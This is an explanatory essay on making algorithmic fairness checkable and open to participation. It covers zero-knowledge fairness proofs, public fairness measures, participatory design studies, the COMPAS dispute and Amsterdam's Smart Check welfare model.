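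Auditors can work with confidential records, and so can journalists if an institution lets them, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. Franzese and colleagues distinguish black-box auditors, who can only submit cases and observe the decisions, from white-box auditors, who also see the model and its training data. A black-box audit may reveal a gap but not its cause, so the model's owner can blame an overlooked bug. Franzese and colleagues argue that companies won't accept white-box audits in practice, because they expose trade secrets and, in fields such as medicine, may break privacy law. This is a weaker excuse for a public agency, which has no competitors and can write access for auditors into its contracts with vendors.

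The public also has to trust the auditor. Toreini and colleagues point out that fairness auditing has nothing like the established qualifications and procedures of financial auditing. Cryptography is attractive because a company can keep its model secret and the public doesn't have to trust an auditor's calculation.

### From commitment to public check

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose a woman wants to convince a color-blind friend that two balls have different colors without telling him which one is red. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct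 answers should convince him that the colors differ, and he still doesn't know which ball is red.

The city could prove something about its model in four steps.

1. It commits to the model. A computer turns the model and a secret random number into a short string of characters, which the city publishes. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the city can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to.
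2. It makes a precise statement, such as "On the claims in this committed file, the model's selection rates for groups A and B differ by no more than 10 percentage points."
3. It produces the proof. Its computer runs the model on the claims and records the calculation in a form that others can check without seeing either the model or the claims.
4. Residents check it. Their computers run a public program on the string, the statement and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects.

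Franzese and colleagues list the properties that such a proof needs. If the statement is true, an honest city can always convince an honest checker. If it is false, even a dishonest city has only a negligible chance of convincing one. The checker learns nothing about the model beyond what follows from the statement.

The third step often takes thousands of times as much computing as running the model normally. Some proofs, like the conversation about the two balls, also convince only the person who takes part. The city needs a proof that it can publish as a file so that everyone can check it.

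After committing to its data and model, an institution can answer questions that outsiders choose. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on cryptography and machine learning, describes one such system, ZkAudit. The provider commits to its training data and model and proves that the model was trained on those data. Auditors can later ask the provider to run a calculation of their choice on the committed data and model and to prove the result. With such a system, a welfare rights organization could ask for the precision in each group even if the city had published only the selection rates.

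### An encrypted fairness board

Toreini and colleagues designed a public "fairness board", a read-only website with one encrypted entry for each person in the test data. Each entry combines three yes-or-no facts (the person's group, the true outcome and the model's prediction), so there are eight possible combinations. Each entry also has a zero-knowledge proof that it contains one of these eight combinations and nothing else.

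The encryption adapts a method from electronic voting, which also has to count people's choices without revealing them. A mask made of secret random numbers hides each entry, and the masks cancel out when someone combines all the entries. If three people's random numbers are x, y and z, their masks are −xy − xz, xy − yz and xz + yz, which add up to zero. The result is the number of people with each of the eight combinations. A resident of the city needs only these eight totals to calculate all four measures.

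Toreini and colleagues tested the design on a model that predicts which patients need extra care. On data from 3,166 people in an American health survey, the whole process took about 15 hours on a laptop. Nearly 13 of those hours were preparation that an institution could complete before training its model, and most of the rest went into checking the proofs.

Publishing the totals is better than publishing only a certified result, because readers can then correct mistakes in the calculation. For example, the formulas in the article by Toreini and colleagues divide the number of flagged people in each group by the size of the whole dataset instead of the size of the group. Suppose the system flags 180 of 900 people in one group and 10 of 100 in another. The selection rates are 20% and 10%, a ratio of 0.5, but the printed formulas give 18% and 1%, a ratio of 0.06. Anyone with the eight totals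 could notice the error and calculate the correct rates.

Outsiders can use the board to check the calculation, but not the other five claims. Toreini and colleagues assume that the institution encrypts its data honestly, so outsiders can confirm that the entries add up but not that they describe real people correctly. They suggest that someone else could supply the true outcomes, which would reduce how much outsiders must take on trust. The method also doesn't involve examining the model, so it works with any system but can't show which model made the predictions.

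### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Later designs start from the model. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is designed to let the public verify that a confidential neural network is fair. It proves individual fairness, meaning that similar people are treated similarly, but it was slow. According to Franzese and colleagues, a proof about a single decision took around four minutes for a network with only 130 parameters, the model's adjustable numbers.

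Proofs about single cases have since become much faster. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, prove that no change below a certain size in one person's data would alter the model's prediction. For networks with 2.9 million parameters, producing the proof took four to six minutes and checking it took 10 to 14 seconds. These times exclude the features that hide the model, which they expect to add only modestly to the proving time. Such a proof would show a claimant that her result didn't depend on a trivial detail, but not how often the system flags her group.

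OATH, the system that Franzese and colleagues built, proves that the gap between groups is below a public threshold. It also deals with the claim that the fairness board leaves open, that the audited model is the one in use. It works in three phases:

1. The company commits to its model and proves to an auditor that the gap is small enough on a set of test data.
2. People use the service as usual. Each of them sends the auditor a commitment to the question and the answer, from which the auditor can't read either.
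3. The company proves that the gap was also small enough among the people who actually used the service. The auditor checks a random selection of the answers to make sure that they came from the committed model.

The second phase adds little delay, and answers take about a quarter of a second. If the company uses another model for more than a small share of its answers, the random checks will very likely reveal this to the auditor. Franzese and colleagues assume that the company, the auditor and the users don't conspire and that users submit accurate data. True outcomes are rarely known for live decisions, so the third phase is better suited to measuring selection rates than error rates. Franzese and colleagues' certification method also sets a separate threshold for each group. American law forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests,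 so hiring software would need another method.

The main drawback is the time required. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *FAIRZK* that an OATH audit of a model with 42.5 million parameters would take 115 days, because the company has to prove thousands of individual answers. They designed FairZK to avoid this by calculating an upper limit on the gap between the groups from the model's parameters and two kinds of population statistics, without running the model on anybody's data. The statistics are the difference between the groups' averages for each fact, such as income, and how far anyone's value lies from their own group's average. An institution could take these figures from a census, or a third party could calculate them from confidential data and prove that it did so correctly.

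With this method, Zhang and colleagues proved a fairness score for a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on an ordinary laptop. The proof took 16 seconds to check and was 1,175 megabytes in size.

They gained this speed by proving a much weaker statement. For the simplest kind of model, which adds up weighted facts and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, the upper limit is

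0.25 × |sum of (weight × difference between the group averages)| + 0.5 × sum of (|weight| × largest distance from the group average)

Suppose a model uses one fact with a weight of 1, the group averages differ by 0.5, and nobody is more than 2 away from their group's average. The limit is then 0.125 + 1, or 1.125. The gap can never be more than 1, so this limit excludes no possible gap. The limits get looser with each layer of a neural network. Zhang and colleagues report 18 scores for models of both kinds, all above 1.

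The limit also applies to the groups' average scores, which can be close even when the groups receive very different decisions. If everyone in group A scored 0.76 and everyone in group B scored 0.74, the averages would differ by only 0.02, but a threshold of 0.75 would flag all of group A and nobody in group B.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can't establish that an institution chose the right measure. The hospitals whose algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their needs could have proved that its predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients. Couteau and colleagues point out that even choosing how to express a gap is a value judgment. A system that selects 20% of one group and 10% of another has the same 10-point gap as one that selects 60% and 50%, but the ratio is 0.5 for the first system and 0.83 for the second. Someone has to decide whether the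 two systems are equally unfair before anyone can prove that a system's gap is within a limit.

If the city's investigators wrongly recorded honest claims as irregular, a mathematically valid proof based on their records would still lead to a false conclusion about the claimants. A good result also means little if the model's owner knew the test cases in advance, because the model may then be fair only on those cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping test data secret from the owner. Couteau and colleagues assume that the auditor collects the data after the owner has finished training the model.

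Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* that a certificate for a fixed dataset doesn't guarantee fairness once the people using the service change. If a factory closes and thousands of new people claim benefits, last year's proof may not apply to them. The city also needs a new proof whenever it changes the model.

Artificial data require less work from the owner, who has to run the model on them only once for any number of auditors to check the results. An auditor can generate invented claimants with a public program and let a future lottery result determine which ones to use, so that neither she nor the owner can pick convenient cases. But the proof applies only to the invented claimants, and Couteau and colleagues calculate how far the rates could be from those for real people. Suppose no kind of person is more than 1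 percentage point too common or too rare in the artificial population. A rate could then be wrong by up to 4 points for a group that makes up half of that population, and by up to 50 points for a group that makes up 5% of it. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small groups, for which real data are also scarcest.

### A proof that almost nobody can read

Suppose the city adopts a large neural network and replaces the figures on its website with a FairZK proof. A resident can download the file and use her laptop to confirm within seconds that the committed model has a fairness score of 55, without trusting a calculation by the city or an auditor. She would still have to find out what the score means.

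The experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how hard it is to infer the gap from the score. On income data, one neural network scored 57 and had a true gap of 9.5 percentage points, while another scored 55 and had a gap of 0.7 points. Comparing scores from different datasets is even less informative. A network that predicted credit decisions scored 301 with a gap of 1.4 points, and one that predicted reoffending scored 173 with a gap of 24.9 points. Among models of the same design trained on the same data, lower scores went with smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest publishing reference scores from public models, but a resident would have to know which reference applied to the city's network.

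With the FairZK proof, the resident can be practically certain that the score is correct and still not know whether the system flags group A more often than group B. The city's closed-door lottery had the opposite problem, since everyone understood the standard but nobody could check the draw.

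## Participatory design and its dependence on the measure

The city could treat a claimant fairly even if she could neither read nor check its figures, but she could do little to help design the system. In participatory design, the people affected by a system share in the decisions about it. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI*, trace the practice to Scandinavia in the 1960s, where its founders wanted workers to help plan their own jobs and workplaces. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union and the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard studied the computer systems that employers were bringing into factories. Union members had to understand these systems before they could bargain over them, and local groups worked through textbooks on the subject. Norwegian unions went on to negotiate agreements that gave workers information about new technology and a say in introducing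 it.

Institutions also use the word "participation" for practices weaker than participatory design. In user testing, the city would watch claimants fill in its online form and fix whatever confused them. In a preference survey, it would ask 500 claimants whether they care more about equal precision or equal false positive rates. In a consultation, it would present its plan, listen to objections and decide alone. These practices can improve a system, but officials choose the questions and can ignore the answers. In participatory design, claimants help decide what is open to discussion, and the city can't settle those matters without them.

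### How much power people get

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to American urban programs, described citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to win people over or correct their attitudes. Informing, consultation and placation come next. Arnstein called these tokenism, because people can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

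*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on Arnstein and others to distinguish four modes of participation in AI projects.

| Mode | What affected people do | In the city's case |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences | Claimants rank three thresholds in a poll |
| Include | Discuss options that others have prepared | Claimants debate the three thresholds with officials, who then choose |
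| Collaborate | Help create the options | Claimants and officials work out possible thresholds together |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | Claimants decide how to study the problem and whether to use a model at all |

For example, Lundgard's five steps would count as collaboration if claimants and the city chose the capabilities and indicators together. Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should aim for ownership.

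In a review of 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, all 80 projects let people influence the user interface. Only eight let them influence the model, for instance the facts it uses or its decision threshold, and only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. In 74 projects, the project leaders chose who took part. None of the projects let participants rule out AI.

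That last result partly reflects how the researchers selected the papers. They included only papers that described the design of an AI system, so a project that participants had stopped would probably not appear. But their interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners also support the result. Interviewees said they could often discuss with participants how to use AI, but not whether to use it. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of people's time.

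*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) gives a more favorable picture, based on public documents about 131 projects. Communities led 39 of them, and only six were public consultations. This is partly because Mushkani left out projects in which people tested a system without influencing any decisions. Participants most often helped define the problem (85 projects), govern the system (72) or evaluate it (57). They seldom helped train the model (16) or develop it (9). Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and warns against treating the collection as a census.

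Both reviews find that few participants are involved in modeling itself, when developers set thresholds and trade one kind of error for another. People who help define the problem or evaluate the system can still influence these choices if they decide which measure the model has to satisfy.

### What it takes to share a decision

Suppose the city invites 30 claimants to decide with it how often the system may flag honest people. The argument that the claimants need a public measure has three premises.

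1. To share in a design decision, people have to understand the options, compare their effects and later see whether the institution kept to the choice.
2. When the options differ in how often a system helps or harms each group, people can compare them only with some measure of how often this happens.
3. People can use such a measure only if they can read it, and can rely on it only if they, or someone they have reason to trust, can check it.

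If the premises are true, people can share in decisions of this kind only if the measure is legible and verifiable.

For example, the claimants and the city might agree to reduce group A's false positive rate from 10% to 5%. A claimant who thinks this means only 5% of flagged people will be honest has misunderstood the agreement, because that share could still be nearly a third.

The claimants also need checks both before and after they choose a threshold. Beforehand, they depend on the city's forecast of what each threshold would do, and officials could make their favorite look best by picking convenient test data. Afterward, they need to know that the system in use really has a false positive rate of 5%. Workers can check a negotiated pay rise on their next payslip, but a claimant can't work out a false positive rate from her own letter.

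### What people can do without a measure

The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because people often influence technology without statistics. *Democratizing AI*, Gilman's policy brief on public participation, describes a man who lost his food service job during the pandemic and applied for unemployment insurance. He had to upload identity documents to a website that didn't fully work on a smartphone, which he used to get online. The site kept freezing, and the agency didn't have the staff to help him. His account is enough to show that the site should work on phones.

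People can also refuse a system. In 2019, a landlord in Brooklyn told tenants that facial recognition would replace their keys. The tenants feared that he would use the data to evict them or share it with the police. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and he dropped the plan.

People can report a barrier or reject a system without a fairness measure, but they can't learn from testimony alone how common a problem is in each group. The 80 honest people whom the city flagged in group A and the 40 in group B might all describe the same experience. They would need the counts to see that honest people in group A were more than twice as likely to be flagged.

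A refusal may also depend on a measure. The Brooklyn tenants' worries included the technology's low accuracy for women and people of color, which somebody had to measure. Claimants might refuse a model unless it flags fewer than 5% of honest people. An unconditional refusal doesn't need a fairness measure, but it can still need verification. Tenants can check for a camera at the door themselves, while claimants would need evidence that the city had stopped scoring them.

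The argument therefore applies to decisions about how a system distributes its benefits and errors, not to every contribution people make. Testimony also matters for those decisions, because people may learn from it that a wrongful investigation can leave someone unable to pay her rent, which a false positive rate does not show.

### Why someone has to choose

A better model rarely makes all the measures equal, so claimants usually still have to choose among them. Chouldechova's identity, which takes only a few steps to derive, shows why.

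Suppose a group has N claimants and a base rate of p. Then pN claims are irregular and (1 − p)N are in order. If TPR is the true positive rate, the system correctly flags TPR × pN claims. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so for every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore

TPR × pN × (1 − precision)/precision

Dividing this by the (1 − p)N claims in order gives the false positive rate, FPR:

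FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × TPR

For the city's two groups, this gives

Group A: (0.20/0.80) × (0.40/0.60) × 0.60 = 0.10

Group B: (0.10/0.90) × (0.40/0.60) × 0.60 = 0.044

Group A's false positive rate is 2.25 times as high as group B's. Precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates.

A more accurate model would lower both false positive rates but not the ratio between them. If precision and the true positive rate rose to 90% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 2.5% and 1.1%. When two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates can be equal only if their base rates are equal, the system wrongly flags no claims, or it catches no irregular claims.

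To equalize the false positive rates, the city would have to give up equal precision, equal true positive rates or both. It could do this by setting a different threshold for each group, if the law allows it. The results might look like this:

| | Present system | Higher threshold for group A | Lower threshold for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (A, B) | 10%, 4.4% | 4.5%, 4.4% | 10%, 10% |
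| True positive rate (A, B) | 60%, 60% | 40%, 60% | 60%, 78% |
| Precision (A, B) | 60%, 60% | 69%, 60% | 60%, 46% |
| Irregular claims caught | 180 | 140 | 198 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 120 | 76 | 170 |

Raising the threshold for group A spares 44 honest people an investigation, but the city misses 40 more irregular claims. If the city instead lowers the threshold for group B, it catches 18 more irregular claims but investigates 50 more honest people. Which option is best depends on how bad each outcome is and who should bear it.

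The claimants might also question the base rates. If many of group A's irregular claims are irregular because documents are missing, and many of its members read the language of the instructions poorly, translating the instructions might halve the group's base rate to 10%. With equal precision and true positive rates, the false positive rates would then be equal too. Officials who ask claimants only to pick a measure or a threshold may never hear this suggestion.

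### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, two sides in a public dispute used different measures to judge COMPAS, commercial software that American courts had been using to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and compared them with criminal records for the following two years. Among defendants with no new offense on record, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

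Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica relied on false positive rates and Northpointe on precision, and both sets of figures were correct.

The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. According to the formula, equal precision and equal true positive rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times as high. The actual ratio was about 1.9, mainly because the software flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72% against 52%). The formula explains why nobody could have equalized all three measures, but it doesn't show that the gap had to be as large as it was.

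The base rates are open to dispute because the data recorded new charges, not new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the recorded difference between the groups is larger than the true one.

The two measures also matter to different people. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how often such scores are right, which is precision, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely the software is to label her dangerous anyway, which is the false positive rate. Defendants had no formal part in choosing the measure. The debate began only after courts had used the software for years, and it mostly involved journalists, the company and academics.

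### Models that vote on food donations

People can sometimes make such trade-offs themselves. Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries. Its staff picked the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to help distribute food more equally and reduce the staff's workload. But sending more food to needy places could mean longer drives for volunteers.

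In the project, published in 2019, staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations each built a model of their own views.

1. Participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last delivery. A learning algorithm estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact.
2. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. They then compared the two models and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five their own rules.
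3. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with the Borda rule.

Under the Borda rule, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose one model ranks a shelter first, a pantry second and a clinic third. Another ranks the clinic first, then the pantry, then the shelter. A third ranks the pantry first, then the shelter, then the clinic. The pantry gets 4 points, the shelter 3 and the clinic 2. The pantry wins because no model ranks it last, even though only one ranks it first.

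Participants wanted some groups to have more votes than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. A staff member also kept the final decision on each donation.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organization receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. It was 68 for the staff's decisions and 42 for the algorithm's. The algorithm also reduced the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Choosing recipients at random would have scored better than either on the Gini index, at 32, but participants also wanted to favor needier places. The median poverty rate in the recipients' neighborhoods was 21.6% under the algorithm and 18.3% under the staff.

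The project supports the argument that participants need figures they can read. The researchers showed all the participants simple graphs of what each group cared about. A staff member learned from them that volunteers minded long drives less than she had assumed. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. Without the graphs, she could not have noticed or raised this disagreement.

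The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about the delivery process, so staff at the recipient organizations represented them. All but one of the participants were white. The results also come from a simulation, which can't show how the algorithm would perform in daily use.

### Negotiating a measure

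The food project let people weigh facts about recipients. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) instead asked 18 people without a background in AI to agree, in teams, on a fairness measure for a model that rates credit applicants. The name stands for the four steps of the process: explain, ask, review and negotiate. In individual one-hour sessions, participants explored eight measures with an interactive tool and ranked their favorites. The researchers then formed three teams of people with different preferences. Each team had an hour to review the measures and agree on a choice, without the researchers joining the discussion.

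One team voted, eliminating unpopular measures until it was evenly divided between two. In the second team, everyone explained their favorites, but nobody changed their mind. They tried to vote, but would accept only a unanimous result. A few people dominated the third team's debate.

All three teams ended up combining measures. Two put conditional statistical parity first, which compares groups only among applicants who are similar in some respect, such as savings. They added measures of individual fairness as a backup, which one member suggested using when somebody complained. The debating team reversed the order, putting counterfactual fairness before the comparison of groups.

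Legibility influenced what people chose. In the team that voted, one member argued against consistency because someone would have to explain how the tool determines which applicants are similar. Eight of the 18 participants found the tool mentally demanding, even with a researcher present.

The agreements were also easier to reach than real ones would be. No lender took part, and nobody stood to lose a loan or money. The teams had to agree on measures but not on how large a gap between groups to tolerate, and in the individual sessions participants' limits had ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. Combining measures can postpone a disagreement, because someone still has to decide what happens when a model passes one test and fails the other.

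### Asking the public about a model

Developers make many choices that affect fairness before anyone calculates a fairness measure. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked visitors to a music-themed science website to make eight of these choices for a hypothetical model that predicts whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. Four choices concerned the model, such as which ethnic groups' data to use and whether to include race and sex. The other four concerned how to evaluate it.

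The choices about the model allow 16,352 different models. Simson and colleagues evaluated each one in every way the evaluation choices allow, which gave 784,896 results. The largest gap between ethnic groups ranged from 0 to 100 percentage points, and much of this variation came from the choice of evaluation. A developer who picks the evaluation after seeing the results can therefore make an unfair model look fair, which is another reason to announce the measure in advance.

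The researchers collected answers from 534 sessions. Participants split almost evenly on whether fairness should focus on the true positive rate or on precision. They agreed much more about the data, with about half choosing to train the model on every ethnic group. The most popular designs came close to the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness.

Guessing would also have produced an even split between the two measures. Fewer than 10% of participants said they didn't understand a question, but the researchers didn't test their understanding, and the FairAware study found that people judge their own understanding poorly. Many participants skipped questions. The model was hypothetical, and the researchers didn't specifically recruit people such a system would affect. This was a preference survey rather than participatory design in the full sense, and Simson and colleagues describe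 it as mostly consultation and inclusion.

The answers also show a danger of majority votes. The second most popular choice of training data was data from white people only, though the researchers suspect their wording may have encouraged this answer. A model trained that way could work badly for everyone else, and those people could be outvoted.

Simson and colleagues suggest letting the public rule out unacceptable options and having developers choose among the rest, which would give people more power than a survey does. The city's claimants could, for instance, forbid any threshold that flags more than 5% of honest people in either group. They wouldn't have to agree on the best threshold, but they would need a figure they could check to know whether the city respected the limit.

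### Indicators for a lending website

In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) studied Kiva, a nonprofit website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders and so influences which borrowers get money. In three workshops of two hours each, nine Kiva employees discussed what would make the recommendations fair and how Kiva could tell whether they were.

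Their concerns went well beyond how often each group of borrowers gets funded. They noticed that lenders may prefer borrowers with clear photographs of smiling faces. They disagreed about whether Kiva should steer lenders toward neglected borrowers or leave the choice to lenders. One employee compared steering to "playing God". The researchers turned these concerns into proposed indicators, including the emotion in borrowers' photographs, the share of lenders who search for loans themselves, and funding rates for different regions and types of loan.

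Participants in each workshop agreed on three indicators. Judging overall fairness was harder, because nobody could predict how improving one indicator would affect the others. One employee suggested setting initial weights and adjusting them after seeing the results. This may be a sensible way to learn how the system works, but Kiva would have to publish each change so that others could tell whether it only made the results look good.

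Neither borrowers nor lenders took part. The researchers had no access to lenders' contact details, and involving borrowers in dozens of countries would have raised practical and ethical difficulties. Their absence may have affected the choice of indicators. One of the most popular indicators was how many lenders return to lend again. Employees reasoned that returning lenders fund more borrowers, which may well be true, but a borrower whose loan the software never recommends might not consider this indicator a measure of fairness.

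The researchers plan to build a dashboard that shows the indicators to Kiva's employees. It could help the employees notice and discuss problems, but Kiva would have to publish the indicators in a form borrowers could read before borrowers could use them to question its decisions.

### Participation as a design fix

In 2020, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned that participation is not a "design fix" for machine learning. They distinguished three kinds of participation, which *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) summarizes. Participation as work includes supplying data for a model without consent or pay. Participation as consultation includes a single focus group about users' preferences. In participation as justice, a community has a lasting, mutually beneficial relationship with the developers and helps decide whether to build a system at all.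 Companies can use the good reputation of participation as justice to make the other two kinds look better, which critics call "participation-washing".

Some practitioners interviewed by Delgado and colleagues said that a little participation is better than none. This is true if the participation changes something, as it would if the city learned from two hours with claimants that its letters are unreadable. But participation does harm if the city then announces that claimants "helped design" a system whose threshold they never discussed, because later critics will find it harder to get a hearing. An institution can reduce this risk by telling participants beforehand which decisions they can change, and afterwards publishing what they proposed and how it responded.

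Participants usually can't veto a system, which is a harder problem. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for instance, could advise the city against a welfare model but not forbid it. Gilman describes public hearings where officials talk at citizens, and warns that people can have little influence once officials are committed to a plan. She recommends involving the public before an institution decides to adopt a system.

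American environmental law offers some evidence that this can work. Since 1969, federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects and let the public comment before approving them. Gilman cites research that associates public participation with better decisions on average, and notes that agencies sometimes abandon projects that are likely to be unpopular. These effects depend on how well the agency organizes participation. But the example suggests people can have some influence without a formal veto if an agency has to publish its reasons early enough for them to object.

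Participation also takes time, and the people most affected by a system often have little to spare. The food project paid $10 an hour. Participants in *EARN Fairness* each received a £20 voucher for two one-hour sessions, and the website survey paid nothing. Simson and colleagues argue that payment may be unrealistic for many governments and nonprofits. That is a reasonable excuse for a short voluntary survey, but not for months of meetings at which everyone except the claimants receives a salary. Gilman says institutions should budget for participation and may need to provide meals, transport and childcare. A city that pays welfare claimants for their time also has to make sure the payment doesn't reduce their benefits.

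Models like those in the food project save participants from voting on every decision, but they may not match people's views exactly. One participant chose his own scoring rules over a learned model, even though the rules agreed with 76% of his answers to test questions and the model agreed with 90%. He thought policy should follow principles rather than his reactions to particular cases. A model also can't notice a new problem or leave in protest. Eight of the 23 participants didn't complete all the sessions, but their models still voted in the simulation. Institutions that use such models should therefore let people inspect, change and withdraw them.

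### Models used everywhere

Participation is even harder in the design of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other developers adapt for many tasks. The city can invite its claimants, but nobody can list everyone a foundation model will affect. Suresh and colleagues argue that this creates a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much any community can shape a model meant for almost every use.

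One study of existing attempts to involve people found that most gave them little power. Developers often pay workers to compare pairs of a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. The workers can't change the aims of the training or decide where companies use the model. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a model's behavior and propose their own. This gave participants more to decide, but they couldn't easily tell how their votes affected the trained model.

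Fairness measures have a similar limit. To calculate a false positive rate, someone has to specify what the model is predicting, what counts as a positive result and who belongs to the population. These questions have no single answer for a general-purpose model, but they do have one when a hospital uses the model to decide which patients to call back. The hospital's patients could help choose a measure for that use.

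Suresh and colleagues propose organizing participation in three layers. The general-purpose model is the foundation. Above it is a "subfloor" of shared tools, standards and rules for one field, such as reproductive health. At the top are particular applications, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility. Patients and clinicians could agree on standards for the whole field, so each clinic wouldn't have to start from nothing. Each clinic's patients could then discuss its own chatbot.

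This proposal gives people a manageable set of decisions, but it leaves the foundation model to its developer. An adapted model can inherit faults from the original that patients and clinicians can't correct. They could still set a limit on the errors they will accept and refuse any model that exceeds it. They will have to measure those errors again if the developer updates the model.

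## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built and tested a system much like the hypothetical city's. Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) was a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city measured the model's fairness, asked welfare recipients for advice and gave journalists the code, then dropped the model after a pilot. Most of the figures below come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

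Dutch officials had reason to be careful with welfare algorithms. The national government had used one to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam's caseworkers check every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find real problems. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was more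 to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

### An explainable model and its records

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for these, such as postal codes.

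They chose an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model learns separately how much each fact raises or lowers the score and then adds up the results, so people can see why an application scored high. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

The design made individual scores easier to read, but it couldn't correct the records that the model learned from. More than half of the cases in those records were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If past caseworkers had been too quick to suspect immigrants, the model could learn to flag them too often, even without a column for nationality.

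### Choosing the false positive share

The city wanted the model to work equally well for different groups, but it still had to decide what "equally well" meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
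| False positive rate: wrongly flagged ÷ all with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants have the higher false discovery rate (which is 100% minus the precision).

The city chose to equalize the false positive share across groups. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear its part of that burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it had more to do with the model's efficiency than with harm to vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to check than the false positive rate, since it doesn't depend on the true outcomes of people who weren't investigated.

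However, equal false positive shares can hide a disadvantage for people who did nothing wrong. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate. Based on the table, this proportion was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If both groups had a false positive share of 14%, their false positive rates would be 26% and 35%, so the model would still be almost a third more likely to flag a blameless applicant who wasn't Dutch.

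The terms "false positive share" and "false positive rate" are also easy to confuse. Even Lighthouse Reports switches between them when describing the city's results.

### Reweighting the records

In 2022, the developers ran the first version on a year of recent applications. Investigators examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

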